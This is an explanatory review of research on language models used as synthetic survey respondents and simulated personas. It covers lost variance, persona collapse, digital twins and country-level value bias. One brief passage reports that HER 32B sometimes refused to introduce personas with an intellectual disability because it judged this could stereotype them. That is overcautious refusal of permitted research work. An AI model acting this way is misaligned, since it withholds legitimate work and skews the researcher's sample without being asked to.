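The λs are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between questions, and each measures the variation along one of 15 independent directions. The ratio is 15 if the questions are unrelated, and 1 if any one answer determines all the others. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. The ratio also equals 15/(1 + 14c), where c is the average squared correlation between two different questions. The square root of c, which gives the typical correlation between two answers, was about 0.20 for people,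 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. A researcher who used the synthetic data to study how attitudes are related would find correlations nearly twice as strong as the real ones.

### Which facts the models rely on

To find out where the extra consistency came from, Suchecki and Florès added the 31 facts to a regression in many orders and averaged how much each fact improved its predictions. Among real people, country accounted for 32% of what the facts could predict and personal values for 37%. In GPT-5-mini, country accounted for 9% and values for 70%. Gemini's figures fell in between.

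Both models relied heavily on whichever value sounded most like the question. For example, how much a person cared about equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about reducing income differences. Among the real people it accounted for 14%, far less than country, which was the best predictor, even though it seems reasonable to guess that someone who values equality wants incomes to be more equal. The layout of the prompt may have contributed, since the values always came immediately before the question. The researchers didn't try a different order.

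For each question, they identified the three facts that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers, then asked the question again for 1,000 personas without those facts. In one version they deleted the three lines. In another they kept the labels and replaced the values with "not recorded", in case shortening the prompt also affected the answers. The variance that the persona produced fell from 0.43 to 0.23 when the lines were deleted and to 0.22 when the values were replaced, so the loss of information mattered far more than the length of the prompt. More than half of the answers changed, compared with about 30% between identical runs.

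The remaining 28 facts became more important once the others were gone, but made up for only 14% to 19% of the loss. The answers also became more uniform, with the share giving the most common answer rising from 45% to 55% on average. On life satisfaction, where the missing facts were income, health and main activity, it rose by more than 26 percentage points. In an earlier run that removed only the top fact, the second-ranked fact became the most important on 13 of the 15 questions.

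The apparent level of agreement in a synthetic sample depends on what the researcher happened to put in the prompt, whereas real opinions don't become more alike when a researcher loses part of the data about the people who hold them. A researcher can't tell from the answers that this has happened, because GPT-5-mini picked an option whether or not it had the relevant facts.

These results come from one survey and two models prompted in English. But commercial bias is unlikely to explain them, because Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples and had little to gain from a negative finding.

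### More detail about each person

Companies now sell "digital twins", which are synthetic respondents built from extensive data about one person, but in the largest test the extra data barely improved accuracy. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng and colleagues, 2026), as summarised by Suchecki and Florès, reports 19 preregistered studies with twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins' answers correlated with their humans' at only about 0.2 on average and varied less than the humans' did. Their accuracy was 0.748, against 0.746 for twins built only from the person's demographics.

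This result is more damaging than the low correlations in the European study because a digital twin's only purpose is to match a particular person, which a pollster doesn't need a synthetic respondent to do. Someone's answers to 500 questions also ought to contain far more information about them than 31 facts do.

The kind of information may matter more than the amount. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2024 study by Park and colleagues in which synthetic respondents built from two-hour interviews predicted people's answers to a US survey better than those built from demographics alone. More computation when answering seems to help less. In a September 2026 Pew Research Center test, models matched real people's answers about equally often at low, medium and high reasoning settings.

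### What the errors do to an analysis

Survey researchers often use regression to estimate how an opinion varies with one characteristic, such as age, while holding others constant. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues compared synthetic answers with real ones from the American National Election Studies. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* reports that the average opinions looked similar, but the regression results often differed markedly and some changed sign. An analyst using the synthetic answers could therefore conclude that support for a policy rises with age when it actually falls.

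The European data show why correct averages would not prevent this. Suchecki and Florès compared the differences between profiles in the models' answers with the real differences. Gemini's differences were about twice as large as the real ones on whether most people can be trusted, but little more than a quarter as large on interest in politics, so no single correction would fix both.

Too little variance also makes a result look more precise than it is. The usual 95% margin of error for an average is

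margin = 1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of respondents. If a model understates s, the margin shrinks although nobody has learned anything more about the population. The table applies the formula to 1,000 respondents, with the standard deviation of the human answers set to 1. The row for GPT-5-mini uses its averages over the 15 European questions. The row for Claude Sonnet 4.6 uses its answers about AI in the workplace, the narrowest set that D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found.

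| Who answers | Standard deviation | Margin for 1,000 respondents | Real people needed for the same margin | Typical error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | ±0.062 | 1,000 | within the margin 95% of the time |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.78 | ±0.049 | about 1,600 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | ±0.023 | about 7,000 | 0.39 |

The average for 1,000 of Claude's synthetic workers was wrong by about 17 times the stated margin of error, even though the sample would look as precise as a survey of 7,000 real workers. GPT-5-mini's typical error was about 10 times its margin.

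The error in the average is a bigger problem than the narrow spread. Even with a realistic standard deviation, GPT-5-mini's margin would be only 0.062, and its error would still be eight times that. The formula assumes that respondents' errors are independent and tend to cancel out, but synthetic respondents share the errors of one model. Using a hundred times as many of them would cut the margin to a tenth but would not change the error in the average. Giving them the right mix of ages, sexes and regions would not fix this either. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, call such a mix necessary but not sufficient for valid answers.

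### Compared with a simple table

Anyone who has some real survey data could use a much simpler method than a language model. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that gives each person the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the US survey, the table predicted 59% of individual answers correctly. The best of the four language models only matched that, and a standard regression reached 62%. On the World Values Survey, the table was right about 39% of the time, while the models were right between 17% and 28% of the time.

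The table needs real answers to the same question, and companies often buy synthetic data because they have none. The benchmark therefore shows that the models add nothing where good data exist, but not whether they are better than guessing where no data exist. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports discouraging evidence on that question. Its synthetic poll came within about 2 percentage points of a real one on approval of President Trump and voting intentions for Congress, which pollsters measure constantly, but was wrong by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The paper's publisher, Verasight, surveys real people and so benefits from this conclusion, but the pattern is plausible because a model's training data contain many published polls on the familiar questions and few on the others.

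Chen and colleagues also simulated the common business decision to target the group that holds a view most strongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group in 50% of the US cases and 72% of the international ones. The gaps it produced between groups were typically more than twice the real size. In one case, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether government should provide for everyone, but the model produced a gap of 74 points.

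The error rates probably overstate the models' faults. Chen and colleagues calculated the real gaps from the whole survey but the models' gaps from only about 100 simulated people per question. Small groups differ by chance, so a sample of 100 real people would often point to the wrong group too. If those 100 people fell evenly into seven political categories, and exactly half of the wider population in each category held some view, the highest and lowest categories in the sample would still differ by about 35 percentage points on average.

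Chance also adds about 6 percentage points to R-squared with seven groups and 100 people. This is similar to the models' median excess in the benchmark, so the benchmark's typical result is weaker evidence of exaggerated group differences than it appears. The most extreme excesses are far too large for chance to explain. Suchecki and Florès largely avoided the problem because they used 14,000 respondents and tested every prediction on people who were not used to fit the regression.

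### Which uses survive

Ranking options is the best-supported use of a model in place of survey respondents. A company with twenty toothpaste ideas mainly wants to know which few to test on real customers, and an error that affects all twenty equally won't change their order. The strongest evidence covers only personal-care products, so a company in another industry should first check whether a model can reproduce the rankings from its past surveys.

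Suchecki and Florès also recommend synthetic respondents for pretesting questionnaires, though they didn't test this use. Mistakes matter less there, because real people will still answer the final version. A model may well spot an ambiguous question or a missing option, but it is a poor guide to how people will react to the format. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, two Claude models changed 10% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model and survey. When the order stayed the same, only 1% to 3% of answers on the US survey changed between runs. The order affects people's answers too, but not necessarily on the same questions or in the same direction.

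The evidence conflicts on whether models can reliably compare broad groups. Suchecki and Florès consider this a suitable use of models, and D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found that several models put age and education groups in roughly the right order on general attitudes to AI. The models had more trouble with attitudes to specific uses of AI at work, and in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, models put groups in the wrong order in many cases, even allowing for chance. Synthetic comparisons can suggest what to investigate, but they are not good enough to act on without human data.

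Synthetic samples are unsuitable for measuring how many people hold an opinion unless recent human data are available to check them, and then the human data may be enough. Pew Research Center has experimented with AI estimates but does not report them as findings. It notes that the estimates stereotype groups, understate disagreement, and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

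Synthetic respondents are least suitable for predicting a particular person's answers or for studying differences within a segment. For example, a retailer might want to know whether young parents in cities disagree about a new service, and which of them would refuse to use it. A synthetic sample will mostly return the typical young parent's answer, with some variation based on the other details in each persona. It is most likely to miss the parents who would refuse for reasons that no profile records. Suchecki and Florès describe a study of two US surveys in which Kumagae and Kaneko measured how far each real person's full set of answers was from the nearest synthetic set. All six models they tested left some real people without a close match. Under the main settings, the models did worse than a program that drew each answer separately from the survey's overall totals, without using any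 information about the kind of person being described.

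## What happens when a model is asked to play many different people?

Current models can play a single character well. In *AgentPersonaBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models long personas, then set them everyday errands that tested one or more traits without naming them. For example, a model playing a vegan had to order a meal from a restaurant website. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each passed between 82% and 85% of the tasks.

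A set of convincing characters can still represent a population poorly, because a model that gives its best guess for each person loses the disagreement among people with similar profiles. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, found a large loss of this kind when predicting votes in a past national election from the values of real Turkish survey respondents. The largest party won 42.6% of the actual vote but 88% of the simulated vote.

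In a simulated society, lost variation can change what the whole group does. In a well-known example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each of 100 people joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If these thresholds run from 0 to 99, everybody joins, one after another. If everyone has a threshold of 50, nobody joins, even though the average threshold is almost the same. User tests also need variety, because a company that tests its customer-service software on simulated customers wants to find the unusual customer who breaks it.

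### 1,144 invented people

The most detailed study of this problem is *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which calls it persona collapse, meaning that many different personas produce a population much less varied than a human one. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for a model's narrow range of advice styles. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues drew 2,000 random combinations of up to 26 attributes, such as age, country, occupation, religion, medical history and hobbies. They then removed impossible people, such as a five-year-old accountant, which left 1,144 personas.

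Eight models played every persona. Most were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and four had extra training for role-play. Each persona rated 44 statements from the Big Five Inventory, a standard test of five broad personality traits, on a scale from 1 to 5. It also judged 131 moral dilemmas and introduced itself three times in free text. Only the personality test was compared with human answers, which came from 2,058 people in the United States.

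### Coverage, uniformity and complexity

A person's 44 answers can serve as the coordinates of a point in 44-dimensional space, where people who answer similarly are close together. Xiao and colleagues used three measures to compare the simulated people's points with those of real people.

Coverage is the share of the human cloud that the simulated people reach. Around each real person, draw a sphere just large enough to touch that person's k-th nearest human neighbour. Then

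coverage = human spheres that contain a simulated person / all human spheres

Uniformity describes how evenly the simulated people are spread over the region they occupy. The measure is the Hopkins statistic:

H = A / (A + B)

A is the sum of the distances from random locations in that region to the simulated person nearest each one. B is the sum of the distances from the same number of randomly chosen simulated people to their nearest neighbours. If the population is scattered at random, A and B are about equal and H is about 0.5. If people form tight clumps, their neighbours are close but most random locations are far from anyone, so H approaches 1. A higher H therefore means a less uniform population, despite the measure's name.

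Complexity estimates how many independent directions the variation has. At each point it is

complexity = −(k − 1) / [ln(r₁/rₖ) + ln(r₂/rₖ) + ... + ln(rₖ₋₁/rₖ)]

where r₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, r₂ to the second nearest, and so on. If people stand along a line, doubling the distance you search from one of them roughly doubles the number of neighbours you find. On a flat surface it multiplies the number by four, and in ordinary space by eight. The formula recovers the number of dimensions (1, 2 or 3) from how quickly neighbours accumulate.

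A simulated population can score well on one measure and badly on another. If the real people's homes were spread across a town and the simulated people stood along a winding bus route that passed near every home, coverage would be excellent, but complexity would be about 1. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a line that has a coverage of 0.89. If the simulated people were instead scattered at random across the next town, their uniformity and complexity would look right, but their coverage would be 0.

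### How the simulated people compared with real ones

Each persona stated whether the person was low, neutral or high on each personality trait. This let Xiao and colleagues measure fidelity, the rank correlation between the assigned level and the test score. They also measured the gap between "high" and "low" personas in standard deviations (Cohen's d). The last four models in the table had extra role-play training.

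| Who answers | Coverage | H | Complexity | Fidelity | High–low gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen 32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
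| HER 32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

All but one of the models had a complexity between 4.6 and 7.3, about a third to a half of the human figure. Qwen3 4B had the best coverage but only half the human complexity. The exception, MiniMax-M2-Her, gave answers that were more complex than people's but rarely close to any real person's. It also barely followed the personas, so some of its variety may be random answering. CoSER-Llama 8B chose the middle option 84% of the time.

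The coverage figures overstate how far the models fall short of people. People score 1.00 because the formula compares them with themselves, and a fresh sample of 1,144 real people would miss some of the spheres too. If k were 5, we would expect such a sample to score about 0.89, not far above Qwen3 4B's 0.80. The personas also came from random combinations of attributes in several countries, so even a perfect portrayal of them might not cover an American sample well. Xiao and colleagues argue that a worldwide reference group would be harder to cover, which would make their estimates conservative. That may be true, but it doesn't address the mismatch between the invented personas and the real people.

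The low complexity is more convincing evidence of collapse, because people with randomly combined attributes should vary in at least as many ways as real people do. Xiao and colleagues also gave Qwen3 32B the profiles of the 2,058 real participants. On a two-dimensional map, the model's answers formed separate clusters, while the real participants' answers formed one cloud.

### More personas or more detail

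Adding personas did not close the gap. When Xiao and colleagues increased the number from 50 to 1,100, coverage and complexity rose only slightly and the clustering got worse. A collection of a million personas therefore does not guarantee a varied population. However, *More Is Not More* (2026), which tested seven models, found that personas substantially increased the diversity of opinions compared with using no persona. Most of the gain came from the first step, stating an occupation, and adding more personas widened the range of opinions more than adding detail to each one.

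Adding detail to personas can make them less distinct within the model and less accurate in prediction tasks. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) measured how far apart personas were in a model's internal activity. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance was 14.4 for personas that gave only age and gender, and less than 6 for the most detailed ones. In marketing prediction tasks, personas with only age and gender were right 62% of the time, compared with 51% to 53% for detailed customer profiles.

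In the European survey experiment, by contrast, GPT-5-mini's answers became more uniform when the researchers removed the three facts that best predicted the answers to each question. The two results may be compatible, because a fact about someone's income probably makes answers about life satisfaction more varied, while a paragraph about hobbies may only distract the model.

Additional training for role-play reduced coverage. CoSER-Llama 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further on literary characters, had a coverage of 0.16, compared with 0.47 for the original model, and its fidelity was also lower. Coverage also fell at each stage from Qwen3 32B (0.64) to CoSER-Qwen 32B (0.56) to HER 32B (0.38), although the last stage, which used reinforcement learning, raised complexity. These are only two series of models, and learning to play characters from novels may be poor preparation for playing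 survey respondents. Xiao and colleagues tested no base models, which have had only pre-training, so their results don't show how much of the collapse was already present after pre-training.

### The problem with very faithful personas

Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a gap of more than 7 standard deviations between "high" and "low" personas. Xiao and colleagues point out that human groups usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations on personality traits, and that psychologists call a difference of 2 "huge".

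This comparison overstates the exaggeration. Men and women, for example, overlap heavily on most traits, but these personas were written to have a particular level of the trait. A fairer comparison would sort real people into thirds by their own scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4.1 standard deviations. By that standard, the gaps for Qwen3 4B and CoSER-Llama 8B are realistic, but the gap for Qwen3 32B is more than three times as large as it should be.

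Much of that gap arises because Qwen3 32B evidently gave nearly the same score to every persona with the same level, whatever the persona's other attributes. Scores run from 1 to 5, so the averages of the "high" and "low" personas can differ by at most 4 points. For the gap to be 13.7 standard deviations, the typical standard deviation within a level must be 0.29 points or less.

Xiao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between fidelity and diversity. Polarised populations do score higher on their fidelity measure, which is highest when no "neutral" persona scores above a "high" one. A researcher who picks a model by its fidelity score could therefore end up with a worse population. But the table doesn't show that lower fidelity brings more realistic diversity, since the two models with the lowest fidelity also had the lowest coverage.

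### Attributes that disappear

The self-introductions suggest that the models use some of a persona's attributes more than others. On average, 89% mentioned gender, 86% country, 57% politics, 30% age and 23% social class. Xiao and colleagues warn that a society simulated this way would look varied in gender and nationality but have little visible economic life.

The figures are rough because software counted keywords. The keywords for men include "he" followed by a space, which also occurs at the end of "the", and those for non-binary people include "they". If the software searched for these strings anywhere in the text, the figure for gender is far too high. The low figure for class might not be a fault. Few people state their social class when they first meet someone, and a persona can reveal it by mentioning a job or a neighbourhood. Without human introductions for comparison, we can't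 tell how often the models should have mentioned class.

HER 32B sometimes refused to introduce a persona with an intellectual disability, on the grounds that doing so might stereotype a vulnerable group. A simulated society built with that model would include fewer disabled people than the researcher intended.

The best recent models drop fewer traits, at least when a trait has an obvious bearing on the task. In *AgentPersonaBench*, GPT-6 Astra satisfied every trait in 81% of the tasks that tested several, usually three. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna did so in 46% of them, compared with 74% of the tasks that tested a single trait. Luna's lower score on several traits doesn't show that traits interfere with each other, because a model with a 74% chance of keeping each of three traits would keep all three only about 41% of the time if the chances were independent.

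### Why did politics hardly matter?

Political identity explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers to the moral dilemmas. With four political categories and 1,144 personas, chance alone would produce about 0.26%, so the label had practically no effect. This is puzzling, because in the matched European survey the personas determined the answers far too strongly.

The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. The European figure covers 31 facts together, including personal values that sometimes almost restated the question, while the moral figure covers a single label. The moral dilemmas also asked whether the narrator or the other people involved were in the wrong. Real conservatives and liberals may largely agree about that, but Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to check this against.

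The instructions probably contributed too. The prompt first told the model to answer entirely from the persona's perspective, then to judge as an "impartial, third-person observer". A model that ignored its persona's politics was arguably following the second instruction. Rerunning the test without the second instruction would show how much it affected the answers.

Answers to the moral dilemmas did vary in some models, but not necessarily because the personas differed. Xiao and colleagues measured variety by the effective number of options used, which is 5 when personas choose all five options equally often and 1 when they all choose the same one. CoSER-Llama 8B scored 4.3, which they count as diversity, though nearly random answers would score about the same. At the other extreme, Qwen3 4B scored 1.2, and all 1,144 of its personas gave the same answer to 17 of the 131 dilemmas.

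### Newer models

*The Chameleon's Limit* included no general-purpose proprietary models, but later tests suggest that the strongest ones also lose variety. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash simulate the participants in 15 published social science experiments. In one comparison, each model's simulated participants gave identical answers within each condition.

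Too little variation makes a treatment's effect look larger, because researchers usually divide the difference between two conditions by the standard deviation within them. If a treatment moves answers by half a point and the standard deviation is 1, the effect size is 0.5. If a model reproduces the half-point shift but its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the effect size becomes 2.5. The three models' effect sizes were wrong by 1.3 to 3.9 on average, while those of a smaller open model, Qwen3.6 35B, were wrong by 0.8. Ye and colleagues were comparing these models with one of their own, so they had an interest in finding faults, but too little variance inflates effect sizes regardless of who runs the comparison.

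The newest models get the direction of most differences between groups right. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 real differences between a group and its country's average. In 14% to 20% of cases, the models gave the group the same figure as the country, partly because they answered in whole percentages. When they gave a different figure, it was in the right direction 87% to 88% of the time.

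Simulated customers may sound alike even when a model is asked to play different types. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) had models play eight types of customer, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer. They estimated the probability that two conversations by the same type were more alike in wording and spelling than two by different types, where 0.5 means the types are indistinguishable. With ordinary descriptions of the customers, nine text models scored between 0.40 and 0.57, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest. The test slightly understates the differences between types, because conversations by the same type always concerned different tasks, while some conversations by different types concerned the same task. This may be why several scores fell below 0.5. Precise instructions about style, such as how often to hedge or use capital letters, raised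 Claude Opus 5's score to 0.67 but hardly affected the Gemini models' scores. The study was a small pilot and measured only how the customers wrote, so two customers who wrote alike may still have wanted different things.

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of persona. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built social networks in which several open models played the users. When four models shared a network, the model behind a user explained 32% of the variation in comments per post, and the persona explained 6%. Most simulations use one model for every persona, so their results may partly reflect how that model writes.

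### Questions with a right answer

Some sameness is desirable, most clearly in mathematics. In *Two-Faced Social Agents*, Suresh (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to play 15 American school students from poorer, middle-income and richer families. Each persona answered 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, a US university entrance test, under three described levels of stress. GPT-5 and Gemini answered every question correctly for every persona.

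When Claude played students, the poorer ones got 95% of questions right and the richer ones 91%, a difference of about one question. This difference was not statistically significant, but it appeared again with 45 personas and 54 questions. Among real students, those from richer families do better on average. Suresh suggests that training against stereotypes may have reversed the gap, but didn't test this.

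The perfect scores count as homogenisation, because real students' results vary. Whether this is a fault depends on if the model is helping a student or simulating one. A student who asks for help with an equation should get the correct answer whatever their parents earn, and a model that helped poorer students less well would do serious harm. But an exam board that tried out new questions on these simulated students would learn nothing about which ones were difficult.

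Real students from every background range from excellent to weak, so a realistic simulation mainly needs variation within each group. Making the poorer personas fail more often would not add that variation. Suresh's personas specified family income, parents' education and test preparation, but not how good the student was at mathematics, so the descriptions included no explicit reason for a student to make mistakes.

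All three models varied their answers by social class on several of 16 preference questions, such as those about taking risks or spending a windfall, but showed no clear difference on others, such as retirement planning. The study had no human answers to these questions, so the differences could be realistic or caricatured.

Simulated people sometimes give the same answer because it is clearly the right one, but this explains only some of the sameness. Özkan asked simulated people, built from the profiles of real Turkish respondents, to choose between options in 16 situations. Their choices were most concentrated when one option was clearly the sensible one, but they also often agreed on matters of taste. In a question about food, 96% chose the same option.

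## Do models give every country the same stories, values and facts?

A persona's country is one of the details that appear most often in models' answers, but the rest of the answer may change little from one country to another. This is easiest to see in fiction.

### One plot for 236 countries

In January 2025, Rettberg and Wigers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all (*AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, 2025). They used the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story" and changed only the nationality.

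In the typical American story, a woman returns to her small home town after stressful years in the city. She learns that the townspeople have lost touch with their history, or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives and she decides to stay. In one Ghanaian story, the village elders are weary and the young people care only about smartphones and the city, until the protagonist organises a festival and teaches everyone traditional dances. In the Norwegian stories, a young woman from a village by a fjord or mountain meets a forest spirit, who warns her that people and nature are out of balance. She, too, usually solves the problem by organising the community.

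Rettberg and Wigers distinguish the surface of a story (its words, names and symbols) from its structure (the sequence of events). The distinction goes back to scholars such as Vladimir Propp, who in 1928 reduced Russian folk tales to formulas in which each symbol stood for an event, such as leaving home or receiving a reward. Two tales with the same formula have the same structure, even if their wording is different.

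The model's stories varied a good deal between countries in their symbols, but much less in their events. The American stories were full of trains, the Palestinian and Israeli ones of olive trees, and the Norwegian ones of whispering forests. The model exaggerated the differences between countries in its symbols and largely left them out of its plots, so counting words alone could overstate how well it adapts to each country.

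The stories from a single country were also repetitive. Of the 50 Norwegian stories, 20 had the title "The Whispering Pines", and 14 of the American stories had the title "The Last Train Home".

Many of the national details look like an outsider's guesses. Freya, a common name for the Norwegian protagonists, is very rare in Norway today, and deep pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords. The best-known Norwegian folk tales have almost the opposite plot. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves his family, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never considers going home.

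Rettberg and Wigers based their finding of a shared plot on a close reading of the stories from four countries and a sample of many others. They did not classify the plots of all 11,800 stories. How similar the plots seem also depends on how much detail we include. Nearly all stories have the same plot if we describe it as somebody dealing with a problem, but a more detailed description would include the forest spirit, which the American stories lack. Still, a community event that revives a small town is specific enough for the repetition to be striking.

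The study did not include human stories written to the same prompt, and some human genres are repetitive too. Rettberg and Wigers cite an analysis of 424 films made by Hallmark, an American producer of sentimental television. In 40% of them, the protagonist returns to their home town.

The prompt may have caused part of the sameness. A request for "a Norwegian story" invites the model to write about being Norwegian, and tradition is an obvious way to do that. A Norwegian who just wanted a story would probably not ask this way. Small changes in wording also had large effects. When the researchers dropped the word "potential", the model usually wrote in the country's language, but they didn't test whether the plots of those stories differed. Results from one small model and one English prompt can't establish that current models tell every country the same story.

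### Whose values does a model express?

Values are easier to compare with those of real people, because people in dozens of countries have answered the same questions in international surveys. Early studies concentrated on the default answers a model gives when it knows nothing about the user. In 2024, Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models with survey data from 107 countries and territories. The default answers were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, according to a summary in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026). Durmus and colleagues had found a similar leaning towards Western populations in 2023.

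In Tao's study, naming a country in the prompt brought the later models closer to that country's real values for 71% to 81% of countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026). *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation* (Qu and Wang, 2024) found that ChatGPT simulated people from Western, English-speaking and developed countries best, though it compared only six countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) concludes from earlier research that adding national context moves a model's answers only part of the way towards those of real people.

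Czolgowski and Iyasele tested whether models are most accurate about the country where they were built, using open models from the United States (Gemma 3), Poland (Bielik) and China (Qwen3). They compared the models' answers for 63 kinds of people in those countries with answers from the World Values Survey. They measured the difference with the normalised Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other, divided by the length of the answer scale.

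None of the models favoured its home country. Qwen3 was least accurate for Chinese people, with a distance of 0.436, which is like moving every answer on a ten-point scale by about four points. Qwen3 was the smallest of the three models, which may have made it less accurate overall but doesn't explain why it did worst on China.

A low distance can also be misleading. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' cultural profiles for all countries lay close together, near the middle of nearly all six dimensions tested. A model that ignored the country's name and always gave middle-of-the-range answers would look accurate for countries near the world average and inaccurate for distinctive ones. The researchers therefore also considered how far the model's answers for each country differed from the global average.

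### What a country label adds

Wang measured how much a country's name contributes to a simulated survey. The real answers came from the European Social Survey and covered 42 questions, with 685 people from each of 30 countries. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small open models from 2024.

For each question, Wang averaged the model's answers by country and correlated the 30 averages with the real ones. The table gives the median of the 42 correlations for Qwen, followed by two simple predictions that use real data from other countries instead of a language model.

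| Basis of the prediction | Median correlation with real country averages |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and year of birth | −0.03 |
| Country name only | 0.52 |
| Gender, age, year of birth and country name | 0.52 |
| Full profile of 20 facts, including country | 0.44 |
| Average of neighbouring countries, no model | 0.55 |
| Region and GDP per person, no model | 0.62 |

Nearly all of the model's ability to rank countries came from the country's name. More detail about each person did not improve the ranking, and it got slightly worse when Wang added political and socio-economic details to a short profile.

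A correlation of 0.52 suggests that the model distinguishes countries, but it doesn't measure how far apart the model places them. If three countries' true averages on a question are 3, 5 and 7, and a model gives 5.8, 6 and 6.2, the correlation is 1 even though the model has removed nine-tenths of the difference between the countries.

Qwen had a milder version of this fault. The standard deviation of its country averages was 22% of the real one when it was given only the country's name, and 28% with the full profile. With the full profile, its answers were also too high on average for all 30 countries, by between 0.36 points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. The average of neighbouring countries was closer to the real level on 41 of the 42 questions, so a researcher who already has data from nearby countries would do better to use those. Wang notes a similar result in *Simulating human well-being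 with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), where ordinary regressions predicted life satisfaction across 64 countries better than four language models did.

Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions. The strongest reversal, a correlation of −0.82, was on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Qwen must have distinguished the countries fairly well to reverse their order so consistently. The survey uses low numbers for agreement on this question, but the prompt gave only the range, 1 to 5, without explaining what the numbers meant. Ten of the 11 questions had scales like this.

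Wang then labelled the ends of the scale in words for 22 of the questions. With numbers alone, adding the country's name made the ranking worse on questions with reversed scales. With labels, adding the name improved the ranking on 8 of the 10 reversed questions in the main analysis and on all the others. The low median in the table is therefore partly due to a badly presented scale, and the model might match the neighbouring-country method at ranking if the prompt were clearer.

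Wang also gave every persona the wrong country, to check that the model used the country named. On questions without reversed scales, the median correlation with the person's real country was 0.56 when the profile named the right country, 0.40 when it named none and 0.34 when it named the wrong one. The correlation with no country named is well above zero because the rest of the full profile contains clues to the country.

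Wang interprets the country label as an assumption about the whole country that personal details do not revise. The experiment with wrong country names doesn't fit this interpretation very well. If the label simply overrode the details, answers given under a wrong label should have matched the named country about as well as answers given under a correct label did. But they matched the named country hardly better than they matched the person's real country.

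The experiments also don't show whether the label leads a model to use survey knowledge or stereotypes. Widely shared stereotypes can be wrong. Wang cites a 2005 study of 49 cultures in which people agreed about the characters of different nations, but their ratings did not match the actual personality traits of those nations' members.

Country mattered much less in Suchecki and Florès's matched European experiment, perhaps because its personas included personal values that were often closely related to the question. Wang's personas did not include personal values, so the country's name may have been the most useful clue available. The studies also used different models, which could have contributed to the difference.

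### Countries beyond Europe

A larger study found nearly the opposite of Wang's result. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* simulated about 70,000 people from 74 countries who had taken a survey about traits such as patience, trust and willingness to take risks. The newest model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' answers agreed modestly with those of individuals and reproduced many of the differences by age, gender and cognitive ability. But agreement was worse when answers were combined by country, and the models only partly reproduced the differences between countries.

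In Wang's study, by contrast, the models could rank countries, but their answers were almost unrelated to differences between individuals in the same country. The median correlation within a country was at most 0.03, compared with 0.21 for a regression on five demographic facts. The subject of the questions may explain some of the difference between the studies. Wang suggests that models reproduce what people have said publicly about a country. Qwen ranked countries best on trust in parliaments and the police. There are many published comparisons of that trust, and probably far fewer of how patient different nations are. But the studies also used different models and personas, so this explanation needs a direct test.

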